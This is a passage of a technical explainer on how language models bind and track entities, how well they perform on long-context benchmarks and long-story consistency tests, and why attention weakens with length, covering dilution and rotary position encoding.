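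Activation patching can show whether a vector contains a pointer to the word or the word itself. In a second prompt, "Bob has the pen, Ann has the coin. Bob has the", the answer is "pen". Copying the last token's vector from this prompt into the original one should have different effects at different layers. If the vector contains a pointer to the first object, the answer should become "key", which is wrong for both prompts. If it already contains the word, the answer should become "pen".

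Prakash and colleagues ran this test on 80 pairs of stories in which two people fill containers with drinks. Vectors from layers 34 to 52 consistently produced the answer that was wrong for both stories, as a pointer would. Vectors from layers after 56 produced the other story's drink every time. The model therefore looks up the word itself between layers 52 and 56 of its 80 layers.

### More than a few pairs

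These experiments used two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used up to 20 and found that order numbers become unreliable in the middle of the list. Other mechanisms then partly compensate.

One of their examples begins "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asks what Tim loves. The other begins "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea" and asks what Ann loves. They copied the last token's vector from the second prompt into the first, just before the model fetched the answer. The new answer depends on what the vector contains:

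| What the vector contains | Answer after copying |
|---|---|
| The pair's place in the list (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer word itself (pie) | pie |
| Nothing relevant | tea |

In Gemma 2 2B, a pair's position in the list almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last pairs. For pairs in the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring pairs. Nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights showed a similar pattern.

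The pointer to the answer word is useful because the attention mask lets each word's vector include information only from that word and earlier ones. If the text says that Tim loves tea and the question is "Who loves tea?", the model can't find Tim by looking for a name whose vector contains "tea", because "tea" comes after "Tim". An earlier step has to get a pointer to "Tim" from the vector at "tea", which can contain information about both. To check that this was a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied vectors that pointed to a word into a prompt that didn't contain it. The model didn't give that word, but it did when they copied the vector from one layer later, after the lookup.

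They then predicted the model's choice among 20 pairs by adding the three signals. The score for pair i was

score(i) = w₁ × bell curve centred on the pair's place + w₂ × [ i contains the name in the question ] + w₃ × [ i contains the word pointed to ]

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The bell curve is wider for pairs in the middle, to represent the model's greater uncertainty about their place. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, this formula scored 0.95. A version that used only an exact place in the list scored 0.44, below the 0.50 scored by treating all pairs as equally likely.

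Adding unrelated sentences between the pairs weakened the signal from the name in the question. With 10,000 tokens of filler, information about position had also nearly disappeared for pairs in the first half of the list, except the first. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

### A map in the key-value cache

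Many questions require more than one link. For example, a reader told "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" can infer that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. Qin and colleagues studied how 11 open models store such relationships across 14 kinds of task. They found something like a map of linked roles, with each person's name attached to their role.

In one experiment, researchers used a prompt about Alice, her daughter Beth and her granddaughter Carol. They replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at "Eve" from a prompt about Daisy, her daughter Eve and her granddaughter Fiona. If the vector at "Eve" contained "has mother Daisy", the model should have named Daisy as Eve's mother. Instead, it answered as though Eve had Beth's place in the first family, as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, including a link stated in a later, unchanged sentence.

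The vector for a name was approximately the sum of a part for the name and a part for the role, as with Feng and Steinhardt's marks. Adding the difference between two role parts to one person's vector, and subtracting it from the other's, made the model treat the two people as if they had swapped roles.

The researchers also tested whether the model works out indirect relationships while reading or only when asked. They started with a prompt in which Carol was Alice's granddaughter, then replaced its activations for "Beth has daughter Carol" with those from a prompt that began "Alice has mother Beth." If the model had already worked out Carol's relationship to Alice, the copied activations would have contained the relationship from the second prompt. In most cases, the model still answered "granddaughter," so it had stored the links separately and combined them when asked. In the exceptions,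 mostly family-tree tasks, the activations also contained some information about earlier links.

The model reads this map through the key-value cache. To name Beth's mother, it has to get from "Beth" to her role, then to her mother's role, then to her mother's name. Qin and colleagues found separate cache entries for the first and last steps. Entries for the first step have the name in the key and the role in the value, and entries for the last step have the reverse. Only a small share of the cache needed to contain information about names.

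Editing these entries created what the researchers call false memories. When they replaced the values that lead from Alice's role to her name with values for "Daisy", the model still output Beth as Alice's daughter but now output Daisy as Beth's mother, which contradicts the first answer. This resembles the reversal curse, except that an unedited cache normally holds the entries for both directions of the relationship.

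### When the key changes hands

Suppose the text continues "Ann gives Bob the key". The model could update a record of who has what as it reads, or it could leave the earlier activations alone and gather the relevant sentences when asked. Its answers alone may not show which it does. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) found in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* that large models can track objects through short stories more accurately than people, but either method could produce that result.

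In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found evidence for gathering. Their prompts describe the contents of seven boxes, then put objects in, take them out or move them, and end with a phrase like "Box 1 contains the". The researchers trained linear probes on CodeLlama 13B's activations at that last "the". Probes for whether an object was in the box named in that phrase were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes for which box each object was in stayed below 30%, compared with about 12% for guessing. These figures count only objects that the prompt mentions.

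The vector therefore seems to contain the state of one box rather than all seven. A failed linear probe doesn't prove that information is missing, but Tang and colleagues also found no updated record at the sentences that describe the changes. The box's earlier and final contents became readable at about the same layers, which suggests that the model combines the relevant sentences in parallel rather than working through the changes one after another in successive layers.

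This method makes removal difficult because the model has to ignore an object that an earlier sentence placed in the box. Tang and colleagues found that the model attaches a "remove" tag to the object's name in the sentence that removes it. Erasing this tag made the object reappear in the answer, while erasing the corresponding information at the box number had no effect. The tag evidently applies to the object regardless of which box the sentence mentions.

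They used this to predict errors that the original test couldn't reveal:

| Situation | Object wrongly left out, CodeLlama 13B | Object wrongly left out, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes each contain a pill, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

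Erasing the tag corrected 59% to 74% of the errors in the first two situations, which is good evidence that the tag caused them. It corrected fewer in the third, where the model also has to get the order of events right. The larger model almost never failed there, so it must have some way to account for order.

Models can learn to compute an updated state if their training requires it. For instance, researchers have found the current board position in the activations of models trained on moves from the game Othello. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to give the order of a few objects after every step in a series of rearrangements. The models didn't simulate the steps one by one. They learned to combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on:

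a₁ a₂ a₃ a₄ = ( a₁ a₂ )( a₃ a₄ )

Each round doubles the number of steps covered, so 8 steps take three rounds and about 1,000 take ten. Some models also used a shortcut, first working out whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders. This version was sometimes less reliable on long sequences.

The two studies are compatible because they used different tasks to train and test models. Tang and colleagues suggest that a model has less need to keep an updated state when it processes ordinary text, since the sentences name the objects they affect and the model can find them later. In a series of rearrangements, the answer isn't written anywhere in the prompt.

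### The limit on long chains of changes

However many layers a model has, some chains of changes are too long for it to follow. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives the example of five people who each have a coin, all dimes except Carl's. The people then trade coins in pairs. To say who ends up with Carl's coin, a model has to follow the trades in order.

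A light switch is much easier to track than trades among five people. Its final position depends only on whether the number of presses is even or odd, so the model can count them all at once. But the order of the trades matters, and no known method reduces the problem to a fixed number of parallel steps. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can perform only a fixed number of such steps, however long the text is. If the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as is widely conjectured, no such transformer can get the right answer for every series of trades. Merrill and colleagues proved the same limit for S4 and Mamba, two designs that process text through a running state. An older recurrent network can follow the trades with one layer because it updates its state at every step.

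The theorem concerns texts of unlimited length. Combining steps in pairs takes only about 20 rounds for a million trades, so a deep model could in principle handle very long texts, but models may not learn that solution in training. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), small transformers trained directly on swaps between variables didn't fully learn the task, even on sequences no longer than those in training, which had at most 256 changes.

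A model can get around the limit by writing out its reasoning, just as writing "Texas" first helps with a two-hop question. Once it has written down who has which coin after one trade, the next trade requires only one update, so it can perform more steps by writing more. Tang and colleagues suggest that writing out intermediate results also helps by shortening the stretch of text over which the model has to preserve information. In their probes, the information linking a removed object to its box grew weaker as the number of changes increased.

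The method requires at least one written update per change, and a mistake in one update can carry into later ones. In the same benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5, two versions of GPT-6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did well when each change gave a variable a new value, but their accuracy fell to chance on swaps once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

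## How well models track information across long documents

A model can be excellent at one kind of long-document task and poor at another, so a single score for "long context" can mislead. There are four main tasks:

- Finding one item, such as the sentence in a novel that gives a character's birthday.
- Telling similar items apart, such as picking out the third of eight letters from the same person.
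- Combining many items, such as adding up every payment in a year of invoices.
- Staying consistent while writing, such as keeping a character's eyes the same colour from one chapter to the next.

By late 2026 the best models almost never failed at the first two tasks in texts of up to about a million tokens. They still made mistakes when they had to combine many items, and the 2026 models tested on long stories still contradicted themselves.

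### Finding one item

The best-known result about long prompts comes from *Lost in the Middle*, which Liu, Lin and colleagues published in 2023. They gave models a question and 10 to 30 passages, one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Accuracy was highest when it came first or last and lower when it was in the middle. With 20 or more passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse when the answer was in the least favorable position than when it had no passages and had to answer from its weights. The prompts in the study had only about 2,000 to 6,000 tokens. The result describes models from 2023, though people still quote it as a general property of language models.

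The needle test, which Wu and colleagues used to find retrieval heads, also dates from 2023. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) ran 125 versions of it with documents of 16,000 to about 500,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 60% of them correctly, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 80%.

Those figures understate how well the models find information. Opus 4.5 can take in only 200,000 tokens, so the longest documents didn't fit. Sol's window holds about a million, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a later model, reports that Sol scored 91.5% on a harder test with texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. Part of Sol's shortfall on the needle test therefore probably comes from how the researchers ran it. Both models scored 100% when they could search the documents with ordinary commands instead of taking them in whole.

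### Telling similar items apart

The needle test is easy partly because nothing else in the text resembles the needle. MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) removes that advantage. The prompt is a long artificial conversation in which a user asks for many short pieces of writing and repeats some of the requests. In the eight-needle version, the same request occurs eight times with eight different responses, and the model has to reproduce one of them. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* page gives the example "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs".

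All eight poems are about tapirs, so an attention head that matches on topic can't single out the one to copy. The model also needs the poems' order, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that this kind of information is unreliable in the middle of a list of 20 pairs.

OpenAI's version of the test compares the model's text with the right one:

score = 2 × matching characters / total characters in both texts

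A perfect copy scores 1, and a copy of the wrong poem gets some credit for any wording it shares with the right one. A model that found all eight poems and chose one at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

These are scores on the second version of the test, MRCR v2, with eight needles:

| Model | Score published | Length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1 million | 26.3% |
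| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | February 2026 | 1 million | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1 million | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% |

All of these models accept about a million tokens, so the size of a context window is a poor guide to how well a model uses it. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did little better than choosing among the eight at random.

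The settings differ in several ways. OpenAI's figures cover a range of lengths, including conversations half as long as those used for Claude and Gemini. OpenAI also reports the best score at any effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Figures for a single model also vary. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) lists 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, and AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* gives 78.3% for Opus 4.6. The small gap between Opus 4.6 and Sol therefore means little, but differences in settings can't explain a rise from 18.5% to 96.3%.

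Longer documents still lower models' scores, though less than they used to. Sol's score fell by 17.7 points between the 256,000 to 512,000 token range and the next range up, while GPT-6 Astra's fell by 3.7 points, from 100%. New releases don't always improve on their predecessors. Claude Opus 4.7, the successor to Opus 4.6, scored only 32.2% in the longer range.

### Combining many items

Small error rates matter more when an answer depends on many items. Counting-Stars, one of the tests that Belcak and colleagues used, scatters 32 numbers through a text of up to 128,000 tokens and asks for all of them. In some questions the text first gives a wrong number and then corrects it. With the whole text in its prompt, Opus 4.5 had an average score of 98.5%, but its answer was completely right only 65.1% of the time. That is about what independent errors would produce:

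0.985³² ≈ 0.62

A model can therefore seem almost perfect on a test that gives partial credit and still get a third of the totals wrong when asked to add up the numbers.

In GraphWalks, the items a model has to find depend on each other. The prompt lists the links of a large network, such as "a leads to b", and in one version the model has to name every point a given number of steps from a starting point. If it overlooks a link, it also misses any points that can be reached only through that link. If each point leads to three others, the answer for two steps depends on 12 links in different parts of the prompt, and for three steps on 39.

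Claude Fable 5 scored 79.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 68.1 on this version of the test at a million tokens, according to jc-aiwiki, which copied the figures from Anthropic's system card. The scores don't show how many links the models overlooked, because a model that found every link could still answer wrongly if it lost track of which points it had already reached.

Tests with real documents show a similar gap. LOONG has 1,600 questions about sets of financial reports, legal cases or academic papers. One example is identifying which of three papers cite each other. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered at most 54% of the questions completely correctly, regardless of how they read the documents. Most of their other answers were partly right, since Sol's average score reached 84.6%.

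AA-LCR, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has 100 questions about document sets that average about 100,000 tokens. One question requires ranking industries, excluding broadcasting, by consumer-related infringements over three decades. Sol answered 82% of the questions correctly. Opper's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 81% for Astra, the newer model, on "long-context reasoning", apparently the same test. With 100 questions, chance can move a score by about four points, so the one-point gap doesn't show a difference between the models. Astra's large gain on MRCR doesn't seem to have extended to this test.

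Added length can weaken a model's reasoning even when it has retrieved all the relevant information, so the remaining errors don't necessarily come from overlooked text. These documents are also far shorter than either model's context window.

Novels are a demanding test because a claim about a character's motives may depend on events throughout the book. For *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), Karpinska, Thai and colleagues had readers of recently published novels write pairs of similar claims, one true and one false. GPT-4o, the best model they tested, judged both claims correctly for 55.8% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. This result, like the 2023 one about the middle of a prompt, comes from an earlier generation of models.

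### Contradictions in long stories

All of these tests include a question that specifies what the model should find. When writing a story, a model must detect without such a question that a sentence depends on something it wrote earlier. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts gave only a brief idea, while others supplied an opening, an outline, or both a beginning and an ending.

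Another language model, o4-mini, then looked for contradictions. It picked out passages that might conflict, compared them in pairs and quoted both sides of each contradiction it found. In one story, for example, a patient's file gave his name as Michael Johnson and his identity card said Robert Wilson. The researchers sorted contradictions into 19 types and adjusted for length:

error density = contradictions found / ( words in the story / 10,000 )

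| Model | All contradictions | Facts and details | Timeline and plot | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 9,050 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 5,584 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 8,929 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 4,949 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 1,241 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.45 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1,442 |

Most contradictions involved facts and details, such as names, numbers and appearances, or the timeline and plot. Fewer involved characters' memories and abilities, or changes of style. Models made more errors when they were given only a brief idea, perhaps because they had to invent more facts and then stay consistent with them. All the models in the table date from 2024 or 2025.

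For contradictions about geography, the two conflicting passages were on average 31% of the story apart, the largest gap among the seven types that Li and colleagues report. In a 9,000-word story, that is about 2,800 words, or 3,700 tokens, a tiny part of these models' context windows. Two places chosen at random in a text are on average a third of its length apart, so a 31% gap doesn't show that distance made the contradictions more likely. Li and colleagues nevertheless take the wide gaps as a sign that avoiding such errors requires better long-range memory. The model may instead have failed to use the earlier passage, perhaps because its training mostly rewards text that fits what came just before.

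Li and colleagues also tested whether a model is less certain where it contradicts itself. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy (H) is zero when the model assigns all the probability to one next token, and it grows as the probability spreads over more candidates. In two Qwen3 models, average entropy was higher in contradictory passages than in the whole text, by 12% in one and 19% in the other. The researchers suggest using high entropy as a sign that a passage needs checking. Some of the difference may come from the subject matter, since names and numbers are harder to predict than ordinary prose even when they are correct.

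### How many contradictions there really are

The error densities depend heavily on the model that looks for them. To test their checker, Li and colleagues planted 1,000 contradictions in 200 stories. The checker found 55% of them, and 88% of the contradictions it reported were real. If it performs equally well on ordinary stories, the true number is

0.88 / 0.55 = 1.6

times the number it reports. Planted contradictions may be easier to spot than natural ones, in which case the true number is higher still.

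Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, got far higher figures with a different judge. In stories of about 10,000 words that newer models wrote in one pass, they measured 9.3 contradictions per 10,000 words for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 8.0 for GPT-5.6 Luna, which is from the same family as Sol. These models are unlikely to be dozens of times worse than GPT-5. Wan and Chen counted every contradiction, whereas the code for *Lost in Stories* counts each of the 19 types at most once per story. Their figures would still be 6.2 and 5.4 if counted that way, so most of the gap probably comes from the different judge and its changed instructions.

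Densities from the two studies therefore can't be compared, and neither study gives a reliable absolute rate. Both show that the problem exists, and the second shows that it persisted in models from 2026.

Longer stories are even harder to judge. In an early trial, Wan and Chen gave the judge complete stories, and it reported an average of 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000. The longest stories were five times as long as the shortest but had only two and a half times as many reported contradictions, so the number per word fell by half. Wan and Chen attribute this to the judge being unable to list every contradiction in such a long text. They therefore had it report only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words, while still checking those words against the whole story.

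### Comparison with human readers

People also lose track of stories, and on a narrow version of the task they do worse than models. Drożdż and Heilbron asked 48 people to read very short stories in which someone tidies a room, and then say where an object had ended up. They excluded participants who scored below 50% on a task. This left 41 people for the free-answer questions, who were right 75.3% of the time, and 43 for the multiple-choice questions, who were right 79.3% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were almost always right.

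The readers' accuracy on free answers fell from 87.2% with one object in one place to 65.0% with three objects moving among three places. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference. The number of things to track seems to have limited people more than the length of the text did.

This is compatible with the results on long stories. The texts were only a few sentences long, and readers had 40 seconds for each and could not take notes. Each question also named the object to track. Drożdż and Heilbron do not extend their conclusion to long fiction, and they cite evidence that larger models are worse than people at finding plot holes.

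*Lost in Stories* provides a second comparison with people. Two professional web novelists looked for the planted contradictions and scored 0.28, compared with 0.68 for the automated checker, on a scale that combines the share of contradictions found with the share of reports that were correct. But the writers were paid a dollar per story and finished 200 stories in two days, so their score reflects fast reading. An editor with a week for one manuscript might do far better.

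### Notes and searchable history

Developers increasingly let models work around the limits of their context windows by storing information outside them. In the simplest method, compaction, the model summarizes the conversation when it reaches a set length, and the software starts a new conversation with the original task and the summary. Each summary can leave out a detail that the model later needs.

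GPT-6 Astra can reduce this loss when it runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to OpenAI, it keeps notes that carry over from one context window to the next and can search the text of earlier windows, so it can find a test result or a requirement that is missing from its notes. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental feature.

Models also differ in how much they gain from notes. Anthropic had Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 play the card game Slay the Spire with and without files for saving notes. The files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's, so the benefit depends partly on how well a model chooses what to save and consults it later.

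Belcak and colleagues tested compaction on programming, research and customer-service tasks. They limited Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens at a time, depending on the task. Accuracy ranged from 3.7 points lower to 5.6 points higher than with the full history, and most differences were small. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 70.0% with the full history to 74.8% with a 24,000-token limit.

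The exception was FRAMES, which requires combining facts from up to 15 Wikipedia articles. Both models lost accuracy at every limit, by 1.3 to 3.7 points. A summary written before the model has read all the articles can leave out a fact that only a later article shows to be relevant. Some weaker models also performed poorly. Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6% on SWE-bench Verified at the tightest limit, mostly because it wrote so much that it had little room to make progress between summaries.

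The best summaries contained a nearly exact copy of the task, what the model was doing and planned to do next, and whatever it would need for that, rather than a full account of what had happened. Belcak and colleagues had the models write a new summary after every action. Opus 4.5 did as well as before or better on two programming tests, while Sol lost 2.0 and 3.3 points.

### Whether long contexts are necessary

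Belcak and colleagues argue from results like these that models don't need long contexts at all. They also estimate that generating a token on three open models costs 3.6 to 7 times as much with a window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000.

Some tasks depend on details a summary can't keep. If a model is given the results of thousands of coin tosses, a later question could be about any one of them, and no short summary can record them all. But software can save every result in a file for the model to look up. Some researchers argue that this turns any long text into a series of short ones.

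To test the idea, the researchers put long documents in files and gave the models commands for searching the files and reading short extracts. The table compares this with placing the documents in the prompt. The searching models were limited to 16,000 tokens at a time.

| Test | Opus 4.5, in prompt | Opus 4.5, searching | Sol, in prompt | Sol, searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 (varied long documents) | 68.0% | 67.6% | 70.8% | 72.6% |
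| LOONG, average score | 70.1% | 79.3% | 79.3% | 82.7% |
| AA-LCR | 65.0% | 84.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% |
| RULER (artificial tests, 256,000 and 500,000 tokens) | 62.5% | 95.7% | 65.5% | 96.4% |

Searching did as well or better in almost every case, and the models usually didn't need to write a summary. Most of these questions evidently depend on a small part of the text.

However, the comparison isn't entirely fair to long contexts. RULER's documents are too long for Opus 4.5's context window. On LOONG, Sol produced fewer than 100 tokens per question with the documents in its prompt, while the searching version produced at least 3,800. Some of the gain may come from the extra writing, since writing out intermediate steps helps models combine facts. On LongBench v2, both the amounts of writing and the scores were similar.

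Search also has advantages unrelated to memory. RULER includes questions about which words occur most often, and a model with a command line can have a program count them. That is a good way to get the answer, but it doesn't test whether the model could have counted the words itself.

Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may still benefit from a long context. These are most likely tasks where it isn't clear in advance what to search for. If a novelist asks whether anything in chapter 30 contradicts the rest of the book, no single search term will find the answer, because the model must first identify a detail that might be contradicted.

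### Keeping an explicit record of the story

Wan and Chen tried to solve this problem for writing by giving the model a structured record. Their system, NSTAgent, first plans the chapters and then writes them one at a time. For each chapter, the model sees the plan and the record but none of the earlier text, though it can search or reread earlier chapters. The record has three parts:

- Characters, with each one's current location, goals, knowledge, relationships, possessions and condition.
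- Past events that the plan doesn't mention and that may matter later.
- Promises the story has still to keep, such as a clue that needs an explanation.

After each chapter, the model replaces the record's entries for characters who have changed, adds new events and promises, and removes the promises it has kept. At 100,000 words, the record held about a dozen characters, fewer than ten open promises and, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 158 past events.

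They compared this with a rolling summary, which the model rewrites after every chapter. A rewrite can drop a detail that seemed minor or change a fact without anyone noticing. The table gives the number of contradictions per 10,000 words near the end of the story.

| Story length in words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
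| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

For Luna, the record reduced contradictions by nearly a quarter at 100,000 words but made no difference at 10,000, where a summary can still hold most of what matters. The record cost about the same as the summary.

Wan and Chen then tested the system with parts removed, using 20,000-word stories written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Without the record, the density rose from 8.4 to 9.4, even though the model searched and reread earlier chapters far more often. It made more timeline mistakes and left more plot threads unfinished. When the model couldn't look back at earlier text, the density rose to 9.8, with more errors in exact details. The record therefore supplies facts the model might not search for, while the earlier text supplies wording that the record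 leaves out.

Neither removes the problem. At 7.2 contradictions per 10,000 words, a 100,000-word novel would contain about 70, if the judge's count is accurate and the last chapters are typical of the rest.

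## Why distance and length weaken attention

The design of attention makes retrieval harder in longer texts. Each head must divide its attention among more tokens, and some of those tokens are at distances that were rare or absent in training.

### Dilution

A head's attention weights always add up to one. Suppose a relevant token scores higher than each of the other n − 1 tokens by a margin Δ, and the others all score the same. The softmax then gives the relevant token

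weight = 1 / ( 1 + (n − 1) e^(−Δ) )

A token whose attention score exceeds each of the other n − 1 scores by a margin Δ gets half the attention weight when (n − 1) e^(−Δ) = 1, or Δ = ln(n − 1). Every tenfold increase in context length adds about 2.3 to that margin.

| Tokens in the text | Weight with a margin of 10 | Margin needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 6.9 |
| 128,000 | 0.15 | 11.8 |
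| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 13.8 |

The margin can't grow indefinitely. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos et al., 2024) proves that the attention scores of a transformer with a finite vocabulary stay within fixed bounds, however long the text is. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, no token's weight in a text of n tokens can exceed e^δ / n, so every weight approaches zero as the text gets longer.

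How soon this matters depends on the head. On a computer program of about 4,000 tokens, the average δ in Gemma 2B was 5.7. A head with that spread could put at most 7% of its attention on one token, even if every other token had the lowest score. The largest spread was 14.8. Under the same condition, a head with that spread could keep half its attention on one token in a text of more than two million tokens.

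In real texts, distractors also vary in how high they score. A few that score close to the right token can take most of the weight at any length, while even a million that score far below it hardly matter. If seven wrong poems score 1 below the right one, the right one gets 28% of the weight. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, prove that the number of close competitors determines how much sharper attention has to become as a text grows. With equal distractors, the scores need a multiplier that grows as log n, where n is the number of tokens. On texts beyond its training length, Qwen-7B-Chat predicted best with a multiplier that grew at least as fast as (log n)².

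In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution inside a model with 0.6 billion weights. They trained it to read a collection of short documents, each labelled with a random four-digit code, and output the code of the document that answers a question. They used collections of 256 documents for training and up to 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens, for testing.

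| Documents | Right document's share of the attention output at layer 19 | Questions for which at least one head there ranks it first | Right code given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 98% | 95.8% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 51% | 43.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 33% | 18.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 8% | 0.2% |

The size of the layer's output fell by only 36% between the smallest and largest collections. With the largest collection, the layer still added a large vector to the residual stream, but nearly all of it came from the wrong documents.

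The scores also fell because the larger collections contained more documents that closely resembled the right one, which makes the task harder for any method. A search model that compares each document with the question separately, and so has no softmax over the collection, fell from 95.5% to 20.2%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell by about the same amount, from 95.0% to 16.2%, so its result is weak evidence of dilution.

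The evidence is stronger for the small model, because countering dilution restored most of its accuracy. One remedy comes from *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025), which multiplies the scores by s log n, where s is a number set in training. The weight of the relevant token in the simple example then becomes approximately

weight ≈ 1 / ( 1 + n^(1 − sΔ) )

This no longer shrinks with length if sΔ is greater than one. With 10,000 documents, the change raised accuracy from 0.2% to about 17%. Limiting the later layers to the 256 documents with the highest attention scores at layer 16 raised accuracy further, to 18.8%, close to the search model's 20.2%.

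*AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that attention heads differ too much for one length-dependent scaling factor to work for all of them. For example, a head that needs a broad average over the text would average less broadly if its attention became sharper.

### How rotary encoding represents distance

A head's scores also depend on how far apart the two tokens are. The rotation that most current models use for this is called rotary position encoding, or RoPE. In a head with 128 dimensions, RoPE splits each query and key into 64 pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair r, counting from 0 to 63, turns by

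θ(r) = b^(−2r/128) radians per token

where b is a constant called the base. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, shows why this encodes distance. If the query is at position m and the key at position n, the rotations turn them by mθ and nθ, and their dot product depends only on the difference. The score, before the usual division by √128, is

score = Σ over pairs r of |q(r)| |k(r)| cos( (m − n) θ(r) + φ(r) )

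where φ(r) is the angle between the two pairs before rotation. Moving both tokens 1,000 places along the text leaves the score unchanged.

A pair completes a full turn every 2π / θ(r) tokens. The fastest takes about six tokens, so it can distinguish neighbouring words. The slowest takes about 54,000 tokens at the original base of 10,000, and about 2.6 million at 500,000, the base Llama 3 uses. Because the score is a sum of waves, it doesn't have to fall steadily with distance. Li notes that scores tend to weaken with distance, but not for every query and key.

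### Angles the model never met

When a text is longer than those in training, the slow pairs reach angles that did not occur in training. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation*, calculated that 46 of the 64 pairs in LLaMA 2 complete a full turn within its training length of 4,096 tokens. The slowest of the other 18 turns only 27 degrees. In Llama 3 8B, 29 pairs don't complete a turn within its initial training length of 8,192 tokens, according to Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) in *CoPE*.

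Position angles that a model did not see in training can ruin its predictions. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) ran the original LLaMA 7B beyond its 2,048-token window. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among, rose from 7.2 to more than 1,000. The model failed to answer a question at position 3,000 even when the evidence was only 100 tokens away.

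Training constrains the sum of waves only over the distances it covers. When Chen and colleagues fitted such sums to random values between −1 and 1 within the training range, the curves could exceed 8,000 outside it. If one distant token gets an enormous score, the softmax gives it nearly all the weight, so the head loses the nearby evidence too.

Position interpolation divides every position by the factor by which the window grows. If the window grows fourfold, from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, the model treats position 8,000 as position 2,000, so no angle exceeds those in training. Perplexity was below 20 before any further training, and after 200 training steps it was lower than the original model's within its own window. Without interpolation, training for more than 10,000 steps on longer texts extended the usable window only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens.

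Interpolation also brings the position values of neighbouring tokens closer together, which makes their order harder to distinguish. The loss in performance was small in these tests. A model extended to 32,768 tokens had a perplexity of 7.23 on 2,048-token texts, compared with 7.20 before the extension.

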